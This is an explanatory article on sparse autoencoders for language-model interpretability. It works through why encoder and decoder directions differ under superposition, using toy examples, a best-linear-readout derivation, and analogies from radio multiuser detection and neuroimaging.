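# Roles of encoder and decoder weights in sparse autoencoders under superposition

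## What do the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder do?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Its encoder converts a snapshot of the larger network's activity into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the snapshot. The encoder and decoder each have their own matrix of weights, and the basic design doesn't require the two matrices to match.

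The snapshot is an activation vector x, the list of d numbers that the larger network holds at one layer while it processes one token (a word or a piece of one). In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, d is 512 at the layers most often studied, and in larger models it is in the thousands. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such vectors as opaque to a human reader. Looking at the numbers one at a time often does not help. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

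### Features, superposition and interference

The usual explanation for such neurons goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On their account the units worth looking for are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Each feature has a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions:

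x ≈ a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + a_3 g_3 + …

Here g_j is the direction of feature j, and a_j is its coefficient, the amount of that feature present. Only the step from coefficients to activation vector is linear. Whether a passage is in French, for example, is a complicated function of its words, and the network may need many layers to compute it.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap, and the network is then in superposition. The cost shows up as soon as anything tries to read a feature back. Projecting x onto some direction v in order to measure feature i gives

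v·x = a_i (v·g_i) + the sum of a_j (v·g_j) over all other features j.

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference, a false contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to v.

Sparsity keeps the error from superposition small. A feature is sparse if its coefficient is zero on most inputs, and two sparse features are seldom active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two on-or-off features stored in a single number. One feature pushes the number up by 1 and the other pushes it down by 1, and each is independently present with probability p. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. This happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is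 2p². Storing one feature exactly and discarding the other gives an expected squared error of p, which is fifty times larger when each feature is present one time in a hundred.

The reader in this example must be nonlinear because it treats positive and negative values differently. The best linear readout of the same number explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

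Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn arrangements like this by themselves when trained to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were almost always present, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, the network kept them all and arranged them as a regular pentagon.

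Those features were mostly independent of one another, unlike the features of real text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks on records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text and found that some of the interference was useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, so a network can let their directions overlap and use the presence of one word to help reconstruct the other. A readout still has to suppress the interference that doesn't correspond to anything real. How far large language models depend on superposition is still an open question. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, have reopened it by arguing that individual neurons are easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

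### The forward pass

If activation vectors are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder does this with two equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The list f has m entries, where m is usually much larger than d, and each entry belongs to one hidden unit, or latent. Each latent has one row of W_enc (its encoder direction), one entry of b_enc (its bias) and one column of W_dec (its decoder direction). The autoencoder subtracts a common offset, the vector b_dec, at the start and adds it back at the end. Some designs leave out the subtraction, which doesn't affect what the encoder can compute because changing b_enc can have the same effect.

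For a single latent, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Subtract b_dec from x and project the result onto the latent's encoder direction. Suppose this gives 1.5.
2. Add the latent's bias, which is often negative. With a bias of −0.3, the total is 1.2. This total is the pre-activation.
3. Cut at zero. The pre-activation is positive, so the latent fires with an activation of 1.2. A projection of 0.2 would have given −0.1, and the latent would have stayed silent.
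4. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by 1.2.
5. Add the resulting vector to the contributions of all the other active latents and to b_dec. The sum is x̂, the reconstruction.

Other features often give the projection a small positive value when the latent's own feature is absent. The negative bias in step 2 pushes this interference below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

The latents that fire on a given input are its support, and L0 is the average size of the support over many inputs. L0 is typically small. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 language models with between roughly 16,000 and one million latents and an L0 between 10 and 150. Even in the smallest of these, an L0 of 10 means that fewer than one latent in a thousand fires on a typical token.

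Much of the literature uses "feature" both for the network's own variables and for the autoencoder's hidden units. McDougall and colleagues call the hidden units "latents". The separate term is useful because training does not guarantee that a latent corresponds to something the network represents. A latent's activation is likewise only an estimate of a feature's coefficient.

### The training loss and the unit-length rule

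Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features are. Training adjusts both weight matrices and the biases to lower a loss with two parts, averaged over a very large set of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises lists f that are not sparse. A larger λ makes the lists sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

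Three ways of enforcing sparsity are common. An L1 penalty sets S(f) to the sum of the latent activations, which drives many of them to zero but also makes the remaining ones too small, a bias called shrinkage. TopK needs no such penalty, because the encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied TopK to GPT-4. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), gives each latent its own positive threshold, setting pre-activations below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. The paper pairs JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents.

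The L1 penalty has a loophole. Take any latent, halve its encoder direction and its bias, and double its decoder direction. The latent now fires half as strongly, but each unit of activation adds twice as much, so x̂ does not change and neither does the number of active latents. The L1 penalty for that latent has nevertheless fallen by half. Repeating the trick would bring the penalty as close to zero as one liked without making anything sparser. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues both closed the loophole by holding every dictionary direction at length one. (Cunningham and colleagues also tied the weights, so that each latent had a single direction for both jobs.)

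Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another way to get the same protection. Its penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction, so shrinking the activation and lengthening the direction to match does not lower the penalty. After training, the team rescales every decoder direction to length one and adjusts the encoder to compensate, which leaves the reconstructions unchanged. Rescaling also has no effect on a penalty that only counts active latents. McDougall and colleagues use such a penalty but still renormalise the decoder columns after every training step.

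The convention of giving each decoder direction length one is useful because it makes a latent's activation equal to the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, which puts the activations of different latents in the same units. Encoder directions don't follow this convention and can have whatever length gives activations of the right size, so any comparison of a latent's two directions has to use the angle between them, not their lengths.

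### A linear half and a nonlinear half

Given f, the decoder computes the reconstruction by adding up the decoder directions of the active latents, each scaled by its latent's activation. A latent's contribution doesn't depend on which other latents are active. This matches the assumption that the network itself represents features by adding up directions. Bricken and colleagues accordingly call the decoder the dictionary.

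The encoder has no such simple relation to its input. Shi and colleagues describe three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so projecting one direction onto another gives −0.5. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for each feature, each latent's encoder and decoder directions both equal that feature's direction, and all biases are zero. The table shows what this autoencoder does with two simple inputs and their sum.

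| Input | Projections | Latent activations | Correct coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units of feature 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1 unit of feature 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Both together | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

The encoder is exactly right on each input alone, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When the inputs are summed, the encoder misses feature 2 and underestimates feature 1. The error comes from the encoder, since the decoder would have rebuilt the sum perfectly from the correct coefficients of 2, 1 and 0.

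A ReLU encoder is nonlinear only because different inputs turn on different sets of latents. Among inputs that turn on the same set, it is a linear map plus a constant. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues make a related point in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They separate two tasks, neither of which the decoder performs: detecting which latents should be active, and estimating how large their activations should be. A standard encoder uses the same weights for both.

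Finding the coefficients is also the much harder problem. It requires recovering m unknowns from d measurements, where m is larger than d, and it has a definite answer only because most of the unknowns are zero. Bricken and colleagues note that the exact version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Classical dictionary-learning methods run a search or an optimisation for each new input. A sparse autoencoder replaces this with one matrix multiplication and one cut-off, using the same weights for every input.

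### Toy models use the names in reverse

The words "encoder" and "decoder" swap meanings between research on sparse autoencoders and research on superposition. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of features x into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx, which corresponds to the activation vector, and then recovers the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Prieto and colleagues, working in the same tradition, call the compressing matrix W the encoder and the map that recovers the features the decoder. A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model starts from the activation vector instead, so its encoder recovers the features and its decoder maps them back to an activation vector.

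| Operation | Name in a sparse autoencoder | Name in toy models |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients to activation vector (linear) | Decoder | Encoder |
| Activation vector to coefficients (nonlinear) | Encoder | Decoder |

Shi and colleagues state that the columns of an autoencoder's decoder are candidate estimates of the columns of the toy model's encoder. Even papers on toy models don't all use these terms the same way. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) also starts from known features, compresses them and recovers them, but it calls the compressing matrix the "decoder", as the autoencoder literature would. The notation can also mislead, since Prieto and colleagues write d for the number of features and m for the smaller number of hidden dimensions.

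Confusing the two meanings of "decoder" matters most when applying a theoretical result from one literature to the other. For example, two rare features can share one dimension under a ReLU decoder but not under a linear one. The decoder in that result maps activations back to coefficients, which is what the encoder does in a sparse autoencoder.

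## Why would detecting a feature need a different direction from representing it?

A sparse autoencoder could use one direction per latent for both detecting and representing a feature, as the tied design of Cunningham and colleagues does. Nanda (2023), who repeated Bricken and colleagues' work on another one-layer language model, argues against this in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. He distinguishes each feature's "representation" direction, the vector it contributes to the activation when present, from its "detection" direction, the one to project the activation onto to recover the feature's coefficient. An autoencoder's decoder holds the representation directions, and its encoder holds the detection directions.

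If every representation direction has length one and is perpendicular to all the others, the directions for detecting and representing a feature are the same, because projecting x onto the feature's representation direction returns only its coefficient. If the directions overlap, as they must in superposition, this projection also picks up interference from other features, and another direction may detect the feature better. Nanda wrote that the best detection direction is then "plausibly different", and supported this with a median cosine of 0.5 between the two directions in a trained autoencoder.

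### Two overlapping features

A case with two features in two dimensions makes the argument exact. Suppose the decoder has already learned the true feature directions, so that only the encoder is in question:

d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the unit vectors d_1 and d_2 represent features 1 and 2, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Projecting x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 onto d_1 gives a_1 + 0.6 a_2, so one unit of feature 2 adds as much to the projection as 0.6 units of feature 1.

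A better direction for feature 1 would be perpendicular to d_2, so that feature 2 doesn't affect the reading, and would have a dot product of 1 with d_1, so that one unit of feature 1 gives a reading of 1. The only vector in the plane that meets both conditions is e_1 = (1, −0.75). The same reasoning for feature 2 gives e_2 = (0, 1.25).

| Input | x | Projections onto d_1 and d_2 | Projections onto e_1 and e_2 |
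|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| 1 unit of feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 units of feature 1 and 1 of feature 2 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6, 2.2 | 2, 1 |

The new directions, e_1 and e_2, give the correct coefficients every time, but they can't be used to reconstruct the activation. Adding 2e_1 and e_2 gives (2, −0.25) instead of the original (2.6, 0.8). Only d_1 and d_2 rebuild the activation from the correct coefficients, so no single pair of directions can both detect the features and reconstruct the activation here.

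A negative bias can't fully substitute for changing the direction, because the bias subtracts the same amount from every input, whereas the interference grows with a_2. Suppose a latent projects onto d_1 and has a bias of −0.6. It correctly outputs 0 for one unit of feature 2 alone, but it outputs 0.6 for two units, and only 0.4 for one unit of feature 1.

Since e_1 has length 1.25 and a dot product of 1 with d_1, the cosine between them is 1/1.25 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The cosine between e_2 and d_2 is also 0.8. For any two unit vectors with cosine ρ, the exact readout for feature 1 points along d_1 − ρ d_2, which is what remains of d_1 after removing its component along d_2. This vector has length √(1 − ρ²) and a dot product of 1 − ρ² with d_1, so its cosine with d_1 is

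√(1 − ρ²).

Under this rule, small overlaps barely lower the cosine. An overlap of 0.1 gives a cosine of 0.995, and an overlap of 0.3 gives 0.95. A single neighbour would need an overlap of about 0.87 to lower the cosine to Nanda's median of 0.5.

Many small overlaps can add up to a low cosine between e_i and d_i, even when no two features are near-duplicates. With more than two features, the exact readout for feature i has to be perpendicular to all the other representation directions, so it can use only the part of d_i that is perpendicular to the space they span. The cosine between e_i and d_i equals the length of that part. For example, among 384 random unit vectors in 512 dimensions, a typical pair has a cosine of only about 0.04 in magnitude. But the 383 vectors other than d_i leave only 129 dimensions free, so the cosine between each e_i and its d_i is about √(129/512) ≈ 0.5.

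An encoder direction also has to be longer the further it tilts from d_i. To keep its dot product with d_i at 1, its length must be one divided by the cosine of the angle between them. That length is 1.25 in the two-feature example and 2 when the cosine is 0.5. A commenter on Nanda's post points out that in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder, this dot product is tightly concentrated near 1 for latents that fire often.

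### The price of cancelling exactly

Real activation vectors are not exact sums of dictionary directions, and the remainder acts as noise on the readout. If this noise has variance σ² in every direction, projecting onto d_1, which has length 1, gives a readout with noise variance σ². Projecting onto e_1, which has length 1.25, multiplies that variance by 1.25² ≈ 1.56. For two features with overlap ρ, the noise variance of the e_1 readout is σ²/(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as the directions become more alike.

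Radio engineers faced this trade-off earlier, in systems where several phones transmit at once on a shared channel. Each phone sends its bits on its own signature waveform, and the receiver has to recover one phone's bits from the sum of these overlapping signals. The lecture notes *Linear Multiuser Detector* (Liu and Vinnakota, 2005) compare two simple receivers. The matched filter projects the received signal onto the phone's own signature, like an encoder with tied weights. The decorrelator, like e_1 and e_2, exactly cancels interference from the other phones. It works however strong their signals are, but it amplifies the noise, so the matched filter does better when the interference is weak.

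In the two-feature example, if both coefficients have variance 1, projecting onto d_1 gives a mean squared error of 0.36 + σ², where 0.36 comes from feature 2. Projecting onto e_1 cancels this interference but amplifies the noise, giving an error of 1.56σ². The two errors are equal at σ² = 0.64, and with more noise than that, projecting onto d_1 gives the lower error.

### The best linear readout

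The best direction is a compromise between these two. To derive it, write the activation vector as

x = Da + n

where the columns of D are the feature directions, a is the list of coefficients and n is the noise. Assume that the means are already subtracted, that the coefficients are uncorrelated with one another and with the noise, and that each coefficient has variance 1. Reading feature i by projecting x onto a vector e then gives an expected squared error of

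E(a_i − e·x)² = 1 − 2 e·d_i + eᵀ(DDᵀ + σ²I)e.

The 1 is the variance of a_i. The middle term contains only d_i because the other coefficients are uncorrelated with a_i. The last term is the variance of the readout itself, and the matrix inside it, DDᵀ + σ²I, is the covariance matrix of x. Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives

e_i = (DDᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ d_i.

If the coefficients share a variance other than 1, the same formula gives the direction of e_i, with σ² now equal to the noise variance divided by the coefficient variance.

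*Linear Multiuser Receivers* (Tse and Hanly, 1999) explains the same solution geometrically. The receiver stretches or squeezes the space until the total disturbance, meaning the other signals plus the noise, is equally strong in every direction, then projects onto the target's own direction in the stretched space. If the disturbance is already equally strong in every direction, no stretching is needed and plain projection is optimal. When there is some noise and the feature directions are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), e_i is parallel to d_i only if d_i is perpendicular to all the other feature directions, which is Nanda's condition. With more features than dimensions, there are exceptions.

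The matrix of readout directions, (DDᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹D, equals D(DᵀD + σ²I)⁻¹. If the feature directions are linearly independent, this approaches D(DᵀD)⁻¹ as the noise vanishes. Each readout then gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for every other, so the interference cancels exactly. When σ² is very large, DDᵀ is negligible beside σ²I, so the inverse is close to I/σ² and each readout points in nearly the same direction as its feature's d_i.

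For two features, the best readout of feature 1 points along d_1 − [ρ/(1 + σ²)] d_2, so the readout subtracts less of d_2 as noise increases. The table gives the result for the example above, with each readout scaled to give 1 for one unit of feature 1.

| Noise variance σ² | Best readout for feature 1 | Cosine with d_1 | Reading for one unit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.75) | 0.80 | 0 |
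| 0.1 | (1, −0.65) | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 1 | (1, −0.29) | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 10 | (1, −0.05) | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Trained encoders show something like this partial cancellation. Bricken and colleagues found three latents that respond to different kinds of base64 string, a way of writing binary data as text. Their decoder directions are close together. Their encoder directions are also similar but further apart, which Bricken and colleagues interpret as a way to prevent crosstalk between the latents. In the two-feature example, the decoder directions have a cosine of +0.6, and exact cancellation would give the encoder directions a cosine of −0.6. At σ² = 1, the encoder cosine is 0.07. The base64 encoder directions are still similar to one another, which fits partial cancellation better than full cancellation.

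*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, across all the latents of an autoencoder, those with a close neighbour tend to have a lower cosine between their encoder and decoder directions than more isolated latents. The formula predicts this relationship, but the correlation can't show that interference causes it.

### What the formula leaves out

The derivation gave every coefficient the same variance, but features differ greatly in how often and how strongly they occur. If feature 2's coefficient has variance v, the best readout for feature 1 points along

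d_1 − [ρv/(v + σ²)] d_2.

A feature that is either fully present or absent, and present with probability p, has variance p(1 − p). With σ² = 0.1, the best detector subtracts 0.71ρ of a neighbour's direction if the neighbour is present half the time, but only 0.09ρ if it is present one time in a hundred, because subtracting more would add more noise than the interference it removes. Tse and Hanly note that as an interfering signal's power grows to infinity, the best receiver removes the signal completely, while the performance of plain projection falls to zero.

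The best encoder direction for a feature, unlike its decoder direction, therefore depends on which other features are common in the data. If two datasets contain the same features in different proportions, a feature can have the same decoder direction in both but a different best encoder direction in each.

Correlation between features also changes the best readout direction. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the representations of "December" and "Christmas" overlap because each word is evidence for the other. Suppose the coefficients in the two-feature example have a correlation of 0.5 and σ² = 1. Feature 2 still interferes with the reading of feature 1, but its presence also makes feature 1 more likely. These effects almost cancel, so the best readout lies within two degrees of d_1.

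An encoder can also be judged by how often it makes wrong decisions, since it has to determine whether a feature is present, as a radio receiver has to determine which of two values a bit has. *On the relative error probabilities of linear multiuser detectors* shows that the readout with the least squared error does not always make the fewest wrong decisions. Even with only two overlapping signals, the matched filter makes significantly fewer in some cases.

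The derivation doesn't use sparsity or the ReLU that follows the projection. It explains why encoder and decoder directions should differ, and roughly how, but it doesn't predict the exact weights that training will find.

### Patterns and filters in brain imaging

The same distinction matters in brain imaging, where researchers often train a classifier on data from many sensors to tell two mental states apart, then use its weights to infer which parts of the brain are involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that this inference can be badly wrong, and warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

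Brain-imaging researchers distinguish a signal's pattern from its filter. The pattern lists how strongly the signal appears at each sensor, and the filter lists the weights that extract the signal from the sensors. A pattern corresponds to a decoder direction and a filter to an encoder direction. These researchers call the extraction "decoding", although in a sparse autoencoder the encoder does it.

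In their simplest example, sensor 1 records the signal plus a strong heartbeat, and sensor 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting sensor 2 from sensor 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is absent from sensor 2. Anyone who read the filter as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the signal was equally strong at both sensors.

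In another example, the sensor that is uninformative on its own gets the larger weight. Two conditions differ in their average reading at sensor 1 but not at sensor 2, and the noise at the two sensors is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights (1, 2), because adding twice the reading of sensor 2 lowers the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 without changing the average difference between the conditions. The correlation with the condition is 0.04 for sensor 2 alone, 0.83 for sensor 1 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

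Haufe and colleagues explain that a filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress everything else. Each weight combines these two tasks, and its value doesn't show how much it contributes to each. A weight may be large where there is no signal, small where the signal is strong, or opposite in sign to the signal.

The problem does not go away with more sensors. A simulation of 64 sensors on a grid combined a weak signal, a much stronger distractor and random noise in each of 100 datasets. The filters from three versions of logistic regression had correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true pattern. All three put large weights in a corner of the grid where only the distractor was present. Those weights were consistent enough across datasets to be statistically significant, so a significance test would not have revealed the mistake.

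There is a simple correction for a linear filter. Multiplying the filter w by the covariance matrix of the data, Σ_x, gives a vector proportional to the pattern:

pattern ∝ Σ_x w.

In the simulation, the patterns that Haufe and colleagues computed from the filters correlated with the true patterns at 0.96 to 0.99. Brain-imaging researchers still use the method. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers before interpreting their weights on brain connections.

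The correction also turns the best linear readout, e_i, back into the representation direction, d_i. The covariance matrix of x is DDᵀ + σ²I, and e_i is the inverse of that matrix times d_i, so multiplying e_i by the matrix returns d_i exactly at every noise level. An encoder direction of this kind is a distorted version of the representation direction, and knowing the covariance of the activations is enough to reverse the distortion.

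A sparse autoencoder largely makes this correction during training. Haufe and colleagues show that their pattern can also be found by least-squares regression, as the vectors that best reconstruct the data from the extracted signals. A decoder solves the same problem using the latents' activations as the signals, except that its directions must have length one. Haufe and colleagues add that the regression still makes sense when the extraction is nonlinear, as it is with a ReLU encoder.

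However, if a filter lets some noise through, the noise also appears in the pattern estimated from its output. In an autoencoder, a latent that often fires because of a neighbouring feature can therefore acquire part of that feature's direction in its decoder.

### Reading meaning off encoder weights

Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with neural networks. They often train a linear classifier, or probe, on a network's activations and treat its weights as the network's direction for a concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tests this on artificial two-dimensional activations, in which the concept lies along one axis and a distractor along another direction. The classifier's weights deviate from the concept's true direction to filter out the distractor, while the pattern recovers the true direction. The paper also reports that the weights vary with the random seed and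 the strength of regularisation, especially when data are scarce.

The same concern arises with real language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which vectors would lead to the correct answer. To alter the model's behaviour, they built directions from the averages of the successful and unsuccessful vectors rather than from the probe weights, because a linear classifier's weights also cancel noise and so do not generally point along the difference between the two classes. The correction from brain imaging leads to the same choice, since for a classifier fitted by least squares, the pattern that Haufe and colleagues derive is proportional to the difference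 between the two class averages.

An encoder direction is a reliable guide to what makes its latent fire. In the two-feature example, the dot product of e_1 with d_2 is zero, so feature 2 has no effect on latent 1. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses encoder weights this way, projecting them onto the vectors a language model uses for its input tokens. The result measures how strongly each token's vector would drive the latent if it were present in the activation, but it doesn't show that the latent's feature is made up of those tokens.

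The example shows three ways to misread encoder weights. A reader may take the weight of −0.75 in e_1 to mean that feature 1 has a negative component along the second axis, although d_1 has none. A reader may also assume that the unit vector that excites latent 1 most, (0.8, −0.6) with a reading of 1.25, is a possible input, but producing it would take −0.75 units of feature 2, which is impossible if coefficients can't be negative. Finally, comparing the latents by their encoder directions, which have a cosine of −0.6, would make the two features look nearly opposite, although their representation directions are similar.

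Even sparse encoder weights do not show which neurons represent a feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that a filter with only a few nonzero weights can extract a signal present at many sensors, and that a filter with many nonzero weights can extract a signal present at only one. Nanda used the decoder weights to count how many neurons each latent involved, reasoning that they should lie closer to the true feature direction. About 92% of the latents that fired at ordinary rates were spread over many neurons, and about 4% mostly involved a single neuron.

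## What changes when there are more features than dimensions?

In the two-feature example, each encoder direction could be perpendicular to the other feature's decoder direction and still pick up its own feature, because the plane has as many dimensions as features. With more features than dimensions, no set of encoder directions can do this for every feature.

Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for each of m features, and its decoder directions are exactly right. In the m-by-m matrix W_enc W_dec, the entry in row i and column j is e_i·d_j, the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the projection for latent i. An exact linear readout requires this matrix to be the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity has rank m, meaning that none of its rows is a linear combination of the others. But W_enc W_dec has rank at most d, because every projection is computed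 from the same d activation values. So when m is greater than d, no weights can make the product the identity.

Adding a third feature to the earlier example shows the obstacle:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and d_3 = (0, 1)

Here d_2 equals 0.6 d_1 + 0.8 d_3. Any direction orthogonal to both d_1 and d_3 is also orthogonal to d_2, so no projection can respond to feature 2 without also responding to at least one of the other two.

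### How much a linear readout recovers

The best linear readout from the previous section shows how much is lost. Assume again that the coefficients are uncorrelated with variance 1, that there is no noise, and that the decoder directions, the columns of D, span the whole space. The best readout is then e_i = (DDᵀ)⁻¹d_i, and the share of feature i's variance that it explains is

r_i = d_iᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹d_i.

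These shares are the diagonal entries of Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D, so their sum is the trace of that matrix. Moving a factor from the front of a product to the back does not change the trace, so the sum is also the trace of (DDᵀ)⁻¹DDᵀ. This is the d-by-d identity matrix, whose trace is d. The average of the m shares is therefore d/m.

In the three-feature example, the shares are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.68, which add up to 2, the number of dimensions. For an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on activation vectors of 2,304 dimensions, the average share is 2,304/16,384, or about 14%. Rearranging the directions can increase one feature's share only by reducing the shares of others. Shi and colleagues use the rank argument to reach the same limit. They show that the total squared error of any linear readout is at least m − d, because no matrix of rank d has a smaller squared distance from the identity.

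Making features rarer doesn't raise the 14%, because the interference and the variance of each coefficient fall in proportion. Correlation can raise it, because features that vary together may occupy fewer than m independent directions. Shi and colleagues warn, based on the uncorrelated case, that a linear probe can score badly on a feature that a nonlinear readout would recover well. In a sparse autoencoder, the threshold has to recover what the projection can't, which it can do only if few features are active at once.

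### Two features on one line

The simplest case where recovery succeeds is the earlier pair of features that share a single number, x = a_1 − a_2. Their decoder directions are +1 and −1, so they form an antipodal pair. A ReLU encoder with the same two directions and no bias recovers both features exactly at every strength, provided they never fire together. If the features are either on or off and each fires independently 1% of the time, the encoder still explains about 99% of each feature's variance.

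When two antipodal features do fire together, the encoder's output can be misleading. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an antipodal pair has strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and a third feature with a dimension to itself has strength 0.5. A tied encoder returns 0.2 and 0 for the pair and 0.5 for the third feature, so the strongest feature looks weaker than one with half its strength. The paper calls this "feature shrinking", but its cause differs from that of the shrinkage an L1 penalty produces, since the loss in the paper has no penalty. A better encoder would not help, because strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation vector as strengths of 0.2 and 0.

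The encoder can use the same directions as the decoder for an antipodal pair, or for any arrangement in which no two feature directions have a positive dot product, because the ReLU then removes all the interference from a single active feature. Cui and colleagues prove that as such features become extremely sparse, the feature directions are the optimal weights for their autoencoder and recover the coefficients. Their autoencoder has tied weights by assumption, so the theorem shows that one direction per feature is enough here. It does not show that an autoencoder with untied weights would learn the same direction for both encoder and decoder.

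The favourable case requires directions with no positive overlap between them, and at most 2d such directions fit into d dimensions. With 2,304 dimensions the limit is 4,608, far below 16,384.

### Three features in a plane

The three-feature example has positive overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8, and a ReLU encoder can still read each feature correctly when it appears alone at strength 1. One set of weights that does so is

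- latent 1: direction (1, −0.75), no bias
- latent 2: direction (3, 4), bias −4
- latent 3: direction (−4/3, 1), no bias

Latent 1 has the same encoder direction as in the two-feature example. This direction is perpendicular to d_2, and its projection of −0.75 for feature 3 is set to zero by the ReLU. Latent 3 works the same way. This method doesn't work for latent 2 because d_2 lies between d_1 and d_3, so turning the encoder away from one turns it towards the other. Instead, latent 2 has a long encoder vector parallel to d_2, and its bias keeps features 1 and 3 from activating it.

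| Input | x | Latent activations | Correct coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 unit of feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 unit of feature 3 | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Half a unit of feature 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 units of feature 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 2 units of feature 1 | (2, 0) | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
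| 1 unit each of features 1 and 3 | (1, 1) | 0.25, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

The encoder fails when the feature strengths change. At half strength, feature 2 activates no latents. At double strength, it activates latent 2 at three times the correct amount. Latent 2 also activates on a strong instance of feature 1.

Changing the weights would not fix the miss at half strength. Dividing d_2 by 1.4 gives a weighted average of d_1 and d_3, so latent 2's pre-activation at d_2/1.4 is the same weighted average of its pre-activations at d_1 and d_3. If the latent is silent on both of those inputs, neither pre-activation is positive, so their average isn't either. Any single latent that ignores features 1 and 3 at strength 1 must therefore miss feature 2 at every strength up to about 0.71.

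A method that searched for the sparsest explanation of x would correctly identify feature 2 in the half-strength input, since 0.5 d_2 uses one feature and 0.3 d_1 + 0.4 d_3 uses two. The only reason to prefer the first explanation is the assumption of sparsity. An activation vector of (0.6, 0.8) could come from feature 2 at strength 1 or from features 1 and 3 at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, and no encoder could determine from x alone which features were active.

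A sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong answer. The last input in the table, d_1 + d_3, equals 0.25 d_1 + 1.25 d_2. Both explanations use two features, but the coefficients sum to 2 in the correct one and 1.5 in the incorrect one, so the incorrect one has a lower L1 penalty.

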